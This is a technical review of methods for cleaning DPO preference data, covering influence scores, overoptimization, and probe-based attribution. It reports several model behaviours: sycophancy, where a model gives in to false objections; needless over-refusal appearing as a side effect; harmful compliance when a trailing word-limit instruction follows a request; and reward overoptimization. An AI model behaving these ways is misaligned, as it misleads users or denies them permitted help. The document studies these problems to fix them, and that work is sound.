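For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 48,908 UltraFeedback comparisons for training and 12,227 as the target set. GPT-4's ratings, not human votes, determined which answer was preferred. They first trained each language model to follow instructions on a separate dataset and used the result as the reference model. They then trained the reference model with DPO for one epoch to get the policy for scoring, and retrained it for two epochs on the selected comparisons. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a language-model judge preferred the policy's answer to the reference model's, with ties counting as half.

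The results for Llama-3.1-8B include several useful controls:

| Training data | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 77.61 | 78.41 | 73.75 |
| Random 64% | 74.83 | 75.93 | 68.13 |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 score gap | 80.57 | 81.09 | 80.31 |
| 64% chosen by reward-model gap | 82.68 | 83.76 | 76.88 |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 83.97 | 87.08 | 86.88 |
| The 36% that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 64.25 | 61.15 | 62.81 |

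Training on the random 64% of comparisons gave a worse policy than training on the full dataset, so the improvement depends on which comparisons are kept. However, a filter based on a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model achieved about half of the average gain without a target set or any influence calculation. On UltraFeedback itself, LossDiff-IRM beat that filter by only 1.3 points.

The dropped data was poor but still useful, since the policy trained on it alone beat the reference model on all three benchmarks. The comparison did not include a random 36% sample, so some of the gap between 64.25 and 77.61 could come from training on less data. For Qwen3-8B-Base, however, the policy trained on the dropped data lost to the reference model on Vicuna-Bench, with a win rate of 46.88, though that benchmark has only 80 prompts.

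Zhang and colleagues report average gains over full-data training as percentages, but these appear to be relative increases in the win rate. The last column below gives the average difference in percentage points across the three benchmarks above and a fourth, Arena-Hard:

| Model | Data kept | Reported average gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11.42% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 15.14% | 6.9 |
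| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 16.63% | 11.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 18.28% | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 17.71% | 12.2 |

The Qwen percentage doesn't match the published win rates, which give a relative gain of about 11.2%. The gains are still substantial, and selection beat full-data training for every combination of model and benchmark. It also did so when the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC, a related method whose loss drops to zero once the implicit reward margin reaches 1. Random variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The gains were smallest for the two strongest models, so they may be smaller still for current large models.

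These policies used LossDiff-IRM, the filter that needs less compute. Zhang and colleagues tested selecting data by directly computed influence only on Pythia-410M, where it raised the win rate on UltraFeedback from 75.25% to 85.42%, compared with 86.14% for LossDiff-IRM. The two methods also did about equally well on the other two benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence that truncated influence can select data for a better policy, but it comes from a very weak model, whose average rating from the judge rose from 2.81 to 3.13 out of 10.

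None of the policy experiments isolates the effect of deleting harmful comparisons. The cutoffs always remove both ends of the ranking, so some of the benefit could come from discarding the comparisons that look most helpful. Separating the two effects would require training one policy with only the harmful end removed and another with only the helpful end removed. Of the filter's two parts, LossDiff mattered more for Llama-3.1-8B. Selection by LossDiff alone gave a win rate of 82.42 on UltraFeedback, while selection by the margin alone gave 76.92, slightly below full-data training.

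### How much of the gain comes from better data

Single results in these tables can be off by several points, as an experiment run for another purpose suggests. When Zhang and colleagues added the target set to the training data, the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 2.5 points on UltraFeedback and 5.2 on AlpacaEval, although a quarter more data from the same source should help or make little difference. A difference of this size between two filters on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better. On Qwen3-8B-Base, LossDiff-IRM and two competing methods had average win rates within 0.7 points of each other.

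The cutoffs also depended on the test results. Zhang and colleagues tried removing 0, 10, 20 or 30% from each end of the two rankings, compared performance on the benchmarks used in the final results, and chose 10%. They say they used this value for all models, which would discard at most 40% of the data. But Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M trained on only 52% and 56% of the data, so their cutoffs must have been stricter. Choosing cutoffs this way inflates the gains somewhat, though probably not enough to account for 7 to 12 points.

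The judges are a bigger concern. Qwen3-32B judged the two 8-billion-parameter models, and GLM-4-Plus judged the Pythia models. The researchers swapped the order of the answers to cancel any preference for the first one. They describe the win rate as length-controlled, but the only controls they specify are an instruction to ignore length and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. If selection made the answers longer, or closer to a style that language models favour, the win rate could rise without an improvement people would notice. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for both the training and target sets, so the filter and the judges may favour some of the same qualities.

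Zhang and colleagues also tested errors in the target set by randomly flipping some of its labels before selecting the data. The win rates below are for UltraFeedback:

| Target labels flipped | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.97 | 67.32 |
| 10% | 83.79 | 63.78 |
| 20% | 80.76 | 66.70 |
| 30% | 80.71 | 65.98 |
| 40% | 79.02 | 63.90 |
| No selection (all data) | 77.61 | 61.41 |

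Selection still helped when 40% of the target labels were reversed. This is plausible because random errors partly cancel when the score averages over more than 12,000 comparisons. When margins are near zero, randomly flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the expected target gradient to a fifth of its size without changing its direction. A bias shared by all the labels would change the direction, and random flips don't test for that.

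A target set from a different source would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 comparisons from one of two other datasets to the target set for the Pythia models, which made no consistent difference. But more than half of the enlarged target set still came from UltraFeedback. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method would find biased training comparisons using unbiased target labels. They also don't test a target set built to detect one unwanted behaviour, since the target set they used represents general answer quality.

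The strength of optimization could also explain some of the gain. All the policies were trained for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, and these settings were not retuned after selection. Removing the comparisons with the most extreme scores probably also removes many of the largest gradients, so training on the selected data may move the policy less far from the reference model. If training on the full dataset moved the policy past its best point, a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps might have recovered some of the difference. Training on a random 64% of the data controls for the number of steps but not for the size of each comparison's gradient.

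### Data quality depends on the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison can help one model and harm another, so developers should select data separately for each model. The sets selected for two Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families. The GPT-4 filter improved Llama-3.1-8B on every benchmark, but it left Qwen3-8B-Base unchanged on AlpacaEval and lowered its win rate on Vicuna-Bench by 10 points.

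This evidence is suggestive, but overlap alone is a poor measure of quality because two different selections can be equally good. A direct test would be to train each model on the data selected for the other. If the claim holds, a developer can't clean a preference dataset once and expect the same benefit for every model trained on it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some dependence on the model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ask when a DPO policy makes the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. Let $c$ be the log of how many times more probable the rejected answer is under the reference model:

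$$c = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}$$

The policy ranks the two answers correctly only if its loss on the comparison is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model has $c = 10$, the loss must fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.31 or less. If $c = 30$, it must fall below 0.05. The same comparison can therefore be much harder to learn with one reference model than with another.

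A comparison can also have a low DPO loss even though the policy still favors the rejected answer. With $c = 30$ and an implicit reward margin of 2, the recorded label has a probability of 88% under the implicit reward, but the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem as a negative target margin.

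Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with DPO. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training comparisons that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most publicly available preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of comparisons correctly by probability. This is partly because longer answers tend to have lower total probability, and the chosen answer is usually the longer one.

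### Lower loss and worse answers

A DPO policy can also fit held-out comparisons better while its own answers get worse. Chen and colleagues found that, within a single epoch of DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the policy moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on held-out comparisons was still falling when the win rate began to decline, so early stopping based on that loss would not have ended training before the decline.

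Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using seven values of $\beta$. They compared DPO with SLiC and with IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared penalty for missing a fixed margin. GPT-4 judged whether the policy's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

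For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far, the win rate usually peaked after only a quarter of the first epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. IPO overoptimized less than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve $d(\alpha - \gamma\log d)$ to the gold reward in reinforcement learning, and it also fitted these win rates well, although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

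Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether training statistics could predict the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy and loss both had little relationship with it. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared. This is a serious problem for influence scores, because they predict loss.

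The result still holds in recent experiments. He, Guo and colleagues (*Ultra-DPO*, 2026) trained a DPO policy on Anthropic-HH and found that its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept improving after its win rate began to fall. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together over the range they tested. DPO had the higher win rate while both policies were close to the reference model, so the problem seems to come from moving too far from it.

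The DPO loss measures how well a policy's probabilities predict which of two given answers people prefer, while the win rate measures how often people would prefer the policy's own answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that, even in a simple calculation with known preferences, one policy can have a better DPO loss than another but a worse win rate.

The target-set loss is therefore most useful early in training, when the policy is still close to the reference model. Zhang and colleagues compute their scores after a full epoch of DPO, but some of the policies in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments reached their peak win rate well before that point. Zhang and colleagues use different models and data, so their peak may come later. Measuring the win rate at several points in training before choosing when to compute the scores would show where the peak is.

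### Answers that no comparison mentions

The loss can fail to reflect such a decline because it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. Suppose a policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for all other answers. If training reduces the two answers' probabilities to 0.04 and 0.01, their ratio and the loss stay the same, but the other answers now have a total probability of 0.95, and some of them could be very bad.

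Rafailov and colleagues give an example with conflicting labels, in which two answers each beat the other once and a third never appears in the data. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between the first two answers and for one that always gives the third. They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. An influence score doesn't measure this shift either, because $\delta(t)$ covers only the answers in the target comparisons, so a training comparison could shift probability to bad answers and still be scored as helpful.

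Length is one simple feature that a policy can carry over to unseen answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference model. Adding a length penalty changed the shape of the win-rate curve, but the win rate still fell. Removing length-biased comparisons might therefore correct that bias and still leave the policy overoptimized.

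A drop in the probability of both answers is not always bad. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the probability of the chosen answers fell, win rates improved at first and declined only after a larger drop. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces most of the drop to a small number of unusual tokens. It attributes the drop to DPO's failure to account for the total probability of unseen answers, and adds a regularization term to correct this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and reports less overoptimization than with DPO when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR.

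*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) identifies the gap between the answers in the dataset and those the policy writes as one of the main causes of overoptimization, and reweights the comparisons to resemble samples from the current policy. He et al. address the same gap by keeping the human comparisons and adding a second training term that scores the policy's new answers with its own implicit reward. That reward may be unreliable, since *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit rewards often generalize worse than separate reward models because they rely more on superficial cues in the wording. The same weakness would affect a data filter based on the implicit reward margin.

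*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that earlier theoretical guarantees require either access to the distribution that generated the dataset's answers or a dataset that covers the reference model's answers well. These conditions often fail, for example when developers train a small model on answers from larger proprietary ones. UltraFeedback contains answers from many different models, so this warning probably applies to the experiments of Zhang and colleagues too. The paper proposes a variant of DPO with a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the distribution. These methods change the training procedure, not the comparisons, so a developer could combine any of them with data cleaning.

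Deleting comparisons can also change which answer DPO favours, even if every label is correct. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a policy with three possible answers and only one adjustable parameter, so raising the first answer's implicit reward lowers the second's. Suppose people like the second answer best, then the first, then the third. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer at the second's expense and the expected reward falls. This failure depends on how many comparisons of each kind the dataset contains, so a filter that removed mostly comparisons between the first and second answers could cause it, while one that removed mostly comparisons between the first and third could prevent it.

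## Removing DPO data blamed for a specific behaviour

A win rate averages over many kinds of prompt, but a developer who has noticed one bad behaviour in a trained policy may only want to make that behaviour rarer without harming anything else. To test this, researchers delete the comparisons blamed for the behaviour, repeat DPO from the same starting checkpoint and count how often the new policy shows the behaviour. The results so far conflict, since much the same method removed most of one behaviour and none of another.

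### Tracing harmful compliance to its training data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report the success in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, publishes the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO. The earlier checkpoint, trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate example answers, refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO checkpoint refuses too, but it complies 95% of the time if the request ends with a limit of 50 words. It also complies with many other harmful requests when an instruction about format or style follows them. Nobody planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than errors inserted by researchers.

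The method works with activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads text:

1. Find prompts that trigger the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests, and kept the 150 that only the DPO checkpoint answered, and only with the distracting instruction attached.
2. Feed both checkpoints' answers to the earlier checkpoint and average its layer-20 activations over each answer. Subtract the earlier checkpoint's average from the DPO checkpoint's, then average the differences over all 150 prompts. Call the result $v$.
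3. Do the same for every training comparison, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the chosen answer's. Call this $d(z)$.
4. Rank the comparisons by the cosine similarity between $d(z)$ and $v$.

Adding $v$ to the earlier checkpoint's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when the distracting instruction was present, so the vector seems to capture this particular behaviour.

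The ranking is closely related to an influence score. Consider a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed activations, $\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \theta^\top a(x,y) - \log Z_\theta(x)$. The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the gradient difference $\delta(z)$ in the DPO influence formula is exactly $d(z)$. Now take a target set that prefers the earlier checkpoint's refusals to the DPO checkpoint's compliance. At the start of training, with the identity matrix as the Hessian, the influence score is

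$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{\beta^2}{4}\, v^\top d(z)$$

Cosine similarity divides this dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so comparisons with very large differences don't dominate the ranking. A real language model isn't linear in this way, but *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe-based methods are first-order approximations of a related quantity and are more than ten times faster to compute.

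### Deleting, flipping and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri changed the training set of 378,000 comparisons in three ways and retrained each time. They tested the policies on 120 prompts from real conversations, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked comparisons | 63% |
| Flip the labels of the same 30,000 | 78% |
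| Drop every comparison involving four source models | 84% |

In the top-ranked comparisons, the chosen answer typically complies with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refuses. GPT-4o picked the chosen answers by scoring responses against a rubric, so these labels probably reflect a systematic bias rather than random errors. The probe can still find these comparisons because its target comes from the behaviour itself, not from more GPT-4o labels.

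At the start of DPO, flipping a preference pair should have twice the effect of deleting it, but the measured ratio was about 1.2. The linear prediction could not hold here because doubling the 63% reduction from deletion would exceed 100%.

The probe was tested against two other ways of ranking the comparisons. One used GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of both answers in each comparison, and the other used LESS, a gradient-based approximation of influence, which Xiao and Aranguri adapted to DPO. Deleting data by any of the three rankings reduced the behaviour. The probe did best when 30,000 comparisons were deleted, but the other two did better at the smallest deletion, 3,000, so the probe's advantage doesn't come from picking out the few worst comparisons.

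Scoring the dataset cost about \$30 with the probe, \$320 with gradients and \$500 with the LLM judge. These figures leave out the search for the 150 prompts, which required scoring 3.2 million answers with GPT-5-mini (8,000 requests, each with and without the distraction, and 100 answers to each version from each of two checkpoints). The LLM judge scored about 756,000 answers to rank the whole dataset and needs only a description of the behaviour. For a developer investigating a single behaviour, the judge may well be cheaper overall.

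Side effects were small. Deletion barely changed scores for grade-school mathematics and instruction following, while flipping lowered the mathematics score slightly. Both made the policy slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. This may be partly because deleting the top-ranked comparisons leaves in place labels that reward such refusals. For example, one of the five lowest-ranked comparisons rewards refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. These benchmarks are weak evidence of whether ordinary answers got better or worse.

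Dropping some of the language models that had written the answers worked best, but it probably removed much more data. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the models, out of twenty, whose chosen answers appeared most often near the top of the ranking. If all twenty had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the comparisons, against 8% for the ordinary deletion. Each ranking method also identified a different set of four, so the evidence against any one model is rather weak.

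### Sycophancy that filtering did not remove

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the probe on a different behaviour in OLMo 3 7B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways, such as asking whether it was sure. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Deleting up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons did not lower the rate, although this was a far larger share than Xiao and Aranguri had deleted.

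It was not an exact replication. Blank and colleagues took the activations for the DPO checkpoint's answers from the DPO checkpoint itself, where the original method runs both answers through the earlier one. Writing $a_M(y)$ for the average activation when model $M$ reads answer $y$, their vector splits into two parts:

$$a_{\text{DPO}}(y_{\text{DPO}}) - a_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{SFT}}) = \big[a_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{DPO}}) - a_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{SFT}})\big] + \big[a_{\text{DPO}}(y_{\text{DPO}}) - a_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{DPO}})\big]$$

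The first bracket is the original vector. The second measures how DPO changed the model's activations on identical text, which could reflect anything DPO taught it. Ranking by the sum might therefore pick comparisons typical of DPO training in general. I would not conclude from this filter's failure alone that no filter could work.

Their other experiments make a better case. Only 4% of the comparisons contain more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. In none of those 11 does the chosen answer give in to a false objection. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each answer in the dataset endorsed the user's stance. By its ratings, 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. On their face, these labels should train the policy *not*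 to agree with false claims. Min and colleagues could detect sycophantic labels because they had planted them, but this dataset has hardly any to detect.

The difference comes from which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Under the same test, the larger model gives in to 13.6% of objections and the smaller one to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained 15 DPO policies on the same prompts, with answers from various pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the paired models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates.

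| Training data for DPO | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.5% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 38.1% |
| The same pair with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Only comparisons that GPT-4.1 judged | 21.1% |
| 10,000 random two-teacher comparisons | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Reversing every label is no remedy, since that policy's accuracy on the full question set fell to 39%, from 56% before DPO.

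Blank and colleagues also looked for comparisons that contribute more to sycophancy than others. They scored each comparison by how much a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure made it favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring comparisons produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000, and deleting the highest-scoring ones did not reduce sycophancy. The same method worked on an older dataset, so it isn't obviously at fault.

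DPO increased a narrower behaviour than the word "sycophancy" suggests. The model became more likely to give in when the user objects without offering an alternative answer. When the user names a particular wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards.

### Why deletion fails when the cause is diffuse

Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given two answers to a prompt, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

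$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward equal to the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. DPO therefore favours whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, including unwanted behaviour. For giving in to an objection, the reward is roughly $\log(13.6/0.6) \approx 3.1$. Because only the ratio matters, the policy can end up giving in more often than either teacher, as it did here. It is still unclear which features of ordinary answers make this behaviour generalise to conversations that the dataset doesn't contain.

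Every comparison in such a dataset is sampled from the same two models, so deleting some at random doesn't change the reward $r$ and only makes the estimate noisier. In the random subsets, the effect fades slowly as the number of comparisons falls. Deleting 60,000 comparisons at random from the full dataset would leave about 96,000 two-teacher comparisons, and 100,000 of those alone are enough to produce a rate of 33%. Even if all 60,000 deletions fell on the two-teacher half, about 65,000 would remain, which corresponds to a rate of around 30%.

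A behaviour has a *sparse* cause if only a small share of the comparisons produces it, and a *diffuse* cause if most comparisons contribute slightly to it. The cause of the harmful compliance in OLMo 2 is much closer to sparse, since deleting 8% of the data removed 63% of the harmful compliance. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to compare targeted deletion with random deletion of the same size, and to train on random subsets. A failed filter doesn't show that the cause is diffuse, because a bad filter also fails when the cause is sparse.

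Studies that plant a cause can only show how well attribution works in the easier case, where a small part of the training data causes the behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) plants a concentrated cause on the grounds that an attribution method can only be tested where there is something to find. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it doesn't estimate how often real behaviours have findable causes.

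Changing the source of the answers can still help when the cause is spread across many comparisons. Training only on the comparisons that GPT-4.1 judged, whose answers come from a pool of 23 models, removed more than half of the increase that the full dataset caused. The original DPO data for Tülu 3, another open model, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen models answer the same prompts instead, the rate rose to 27%. They suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. Scoring individual comparisons would not have led directly to this choice about how to build a dataset.

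Predicting side effects for the dataset as a whole may be more promising. In later work, Goodfire forecasts which behaviours DPO will amplify before any training, with an R-squared of 0.9 against what the model then learns. Such a forecast could combine thousands of effects that are too small to notice individually. Ai2 describes one shift that evaluators would be unlikely to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

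### Influence scores without retraining

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used influence scores to explain the side effects of tuning on Anthropic-HH. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then with either PPO or DPO. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. The models did get better at recognizing immoral actions.

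Li and colleagues computed DataInf scores for each stage with that stage's own loss: the next-word loss for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss for PPO, and the DPO loss for DPO. The PPO scores therefore cover only the reward model, not the policy trained on it. The target comparisons paired a model's answers from before and after each stage.

Li and colleagues summarized each stage by dividing every score by the largest absolute score, averaging the results and reversing the sign. The averages ranged from about −0.02 to 0.15. The researchers take a value near zero as typical of cases where a few examples drive most of the change, and their plot of one such case shows most scores near zero. But the average would also be near zero if many examples had opposite effects that cancelled out, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

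The paper proposes using the scores to delete damaging examples, and the ones it shows do look damaging, such as a chosen answer that recommends malware for identity theft. However, no model was retrained on cleaned data, so the paper offers no evidence that deletion would reduce any of these problems. Most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the loss of truthfulness appeared during supervised fine-tuning, so cleaning only the DPO data would have come too late to prevent them.

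### Rewriting an example instead of deleting it

Deleting examples can also have less effect than hoped even when the scores find relevant ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in supervised fine-tuning, where each training item is a prompt with a single answer. They wanted to make four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters decline unanswerable questions either more often or less often. They picked the 1,600 examples with the most helpful influence scores and the 1,600 with the most harmful from a training set of 64,000. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with stock phrases for either declining or agreeing to answer.

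Deleting or upweighting examples by influence score had weak, inconsistent effects that did not reliably beat doing the same to random examples. Deleting twice as many examples didn't fix this. Rewriting answers worked much better. OLMo 2 7B originally declined 47% of the unanswerable questions. Rewriting 1,600 random answers as refusals raised this to 50%, while rewriting the answers with the most harmful scores raised it to 63%. Precision fell from 77% to 68% because the model also declined more questions that it should have answered.

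They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the safety score of OLMo 2 7B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The unmodified model scored 79.2%.

| Treatment of 1,600 examples | Most helpful to refusal | Most harmful to refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Double the weight | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
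| Rewrite as refusals | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Rewrite as compliance | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |

Deleting either of the two scored groups gave the same score, although influence theory predicts that the two deletions should move it in opposite directions. Rewriting answers as refusals helped most when influence scores chose the examples. Rewriting them as compliance did nearly as much damage with random examples as with the best-chosen ones, so on this benchmark the new answers mattered more than the choice of examples. Luo and colleagues also found that the 88.0% result came with a drop from 51.6% to 25.2% on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals.

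Flipping a label in DPO is a limited form of rewriting, since it reverses which answer the model is trained to prefer but keeps both answers. That may be why flipping worked better than deletion in OLMo 2. Full rewriting would replace one or both answers, which requires knowing what the right answer looks like. Stock phrases are good enough for refusals, but no comparable template exists for making an answer more accurate or better reasoned.

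## Other cleaning methods judged by the final policy

Most methods for cleaning preference data flag comparisons with a language-model judge, a group of reward models or simple statistics about the text, rather than with attribution. Several studies have trained policies on the cleaned data. In a benchmark of 13 such methods, deleting the comparisons that a majority of six reward models disagreed with produced the best policy on all four datasets. This majority vote needs no gradients and takes less than six hours on four H200 GPUs for 160,800 comparisons, so influence scores would have to produce better policies to be worth using.

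### Thirteen methods on four datasets

The benchmark is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, built to compare cleaning methods under the same conditions. None of the 13 methods uses influence scores. For each one, they cleaned a dataset, trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen answers, and then tuned it with DPO for one epoch. They compared the result with a policy trained the same way on the uncleaned data. The main methods flag comparisons as follows:

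- **GPT-4o judge:** GPT-4o gives the rejected answer a higher rating.
- **Reward gap:** eight models trained on the dataset itself give the chosen answer the smallest average lead over the rejected one.
- **Voting:** at least four of six public reward models (majority) or all six (unanimous) score the rejected answer higher.
- **Prompt tags:** the prompt is not among the 6,000 most complex or most varied. The labels play no part.

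A separate public reward model supplies the gold reward:

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
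| Reward gap, delete | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| GPT-4o judge, delete | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Deletion by majority vote helped much more on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF than on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. When Yeh and Li repeated it with four other base models, the gold reward rose in all eight tests on the first two datasets, but in only three of eight on the other two. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 ratings and HelpSteer2 has at least three annotators per answer, so these datasets may have fewer wrong labels to remove.

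The gold reward may also favour this method, because the policy learns from comparisons that reward models agree with and another reward model then scores it. Yeh and Li checked the results with two more gold reward models, which mostly agreed, though one of them uses the same technique as a member of the voting committee. That model scored the policy trained on all of UltraFeedback higher than the policy from any of the 13 cleaning methods.

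The results for unanimous voting are puzzling. It deletes only the comparisons that all six models vote against, and majority voting deletes all of these and more. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists of answers to harmful prompts, deleting the smaller set almost halved the gold reward, while deleting the larger set raised it by a third. The three policies rank in the same order under the other two gold reward models. This could suggest that the most clearly wrong labels are worth keeping, but that would be strange. Both flipped versions also scored about 3.2, so perhaps training on this dataset can produce two very different policies, depending on fairly small changes in the data. Yeh and Li do not report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to know whether the 8.478 is just as fragile.

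### Win-tie rates

The benchmark's second measure, the win-tie rate, looks more favourable to cleaning. GPT-4o compared answers from the cleaned and uncleaned policies on 200 prompts, and the rate is the share of prompts on which the cleaned policy won or tied. It was above 0.5 in 45 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

Counting ties as successes puts the break-even point above 0.5, however. If two policies are equally good and the judge calls a share $t$ of the prompts a tie, the win-tie rate is

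$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If 20% of comparisons were ties, cleaning that changes nothing would have a win-tie rate of 0.60. Yeh and Li don't report ties separately, but 20% is realistic. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 called 18 to 23% of prompts a tie when comparing policies trained in different ways. In one test, a policy won on 50.4% of prompts, tied on 22.5% and lost on 27.1%. Its win-tie rate would be 72.9%, which sounds much more decisive than a 23-point lead over the other policy.

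The sample is also small. With 200 prompts, a win-tie rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. If the break-even point is 0.60, only rates above about 0.67 are good evidence of an improvement, and 17 of the 52 results reach that.

The two measures disagree most clearly when Yeh and Li delete UltraFeedback comparisons by reward gap:

| Share deleted | Win-tie rate | Gold reward |
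|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.109 |
| 10% | 0.580 | 3.992 |
| 20% | 0.680 | 3.889 |
| 30% | 0.615 | 3.842 |
| 40% | 0.620 | 3.731 |

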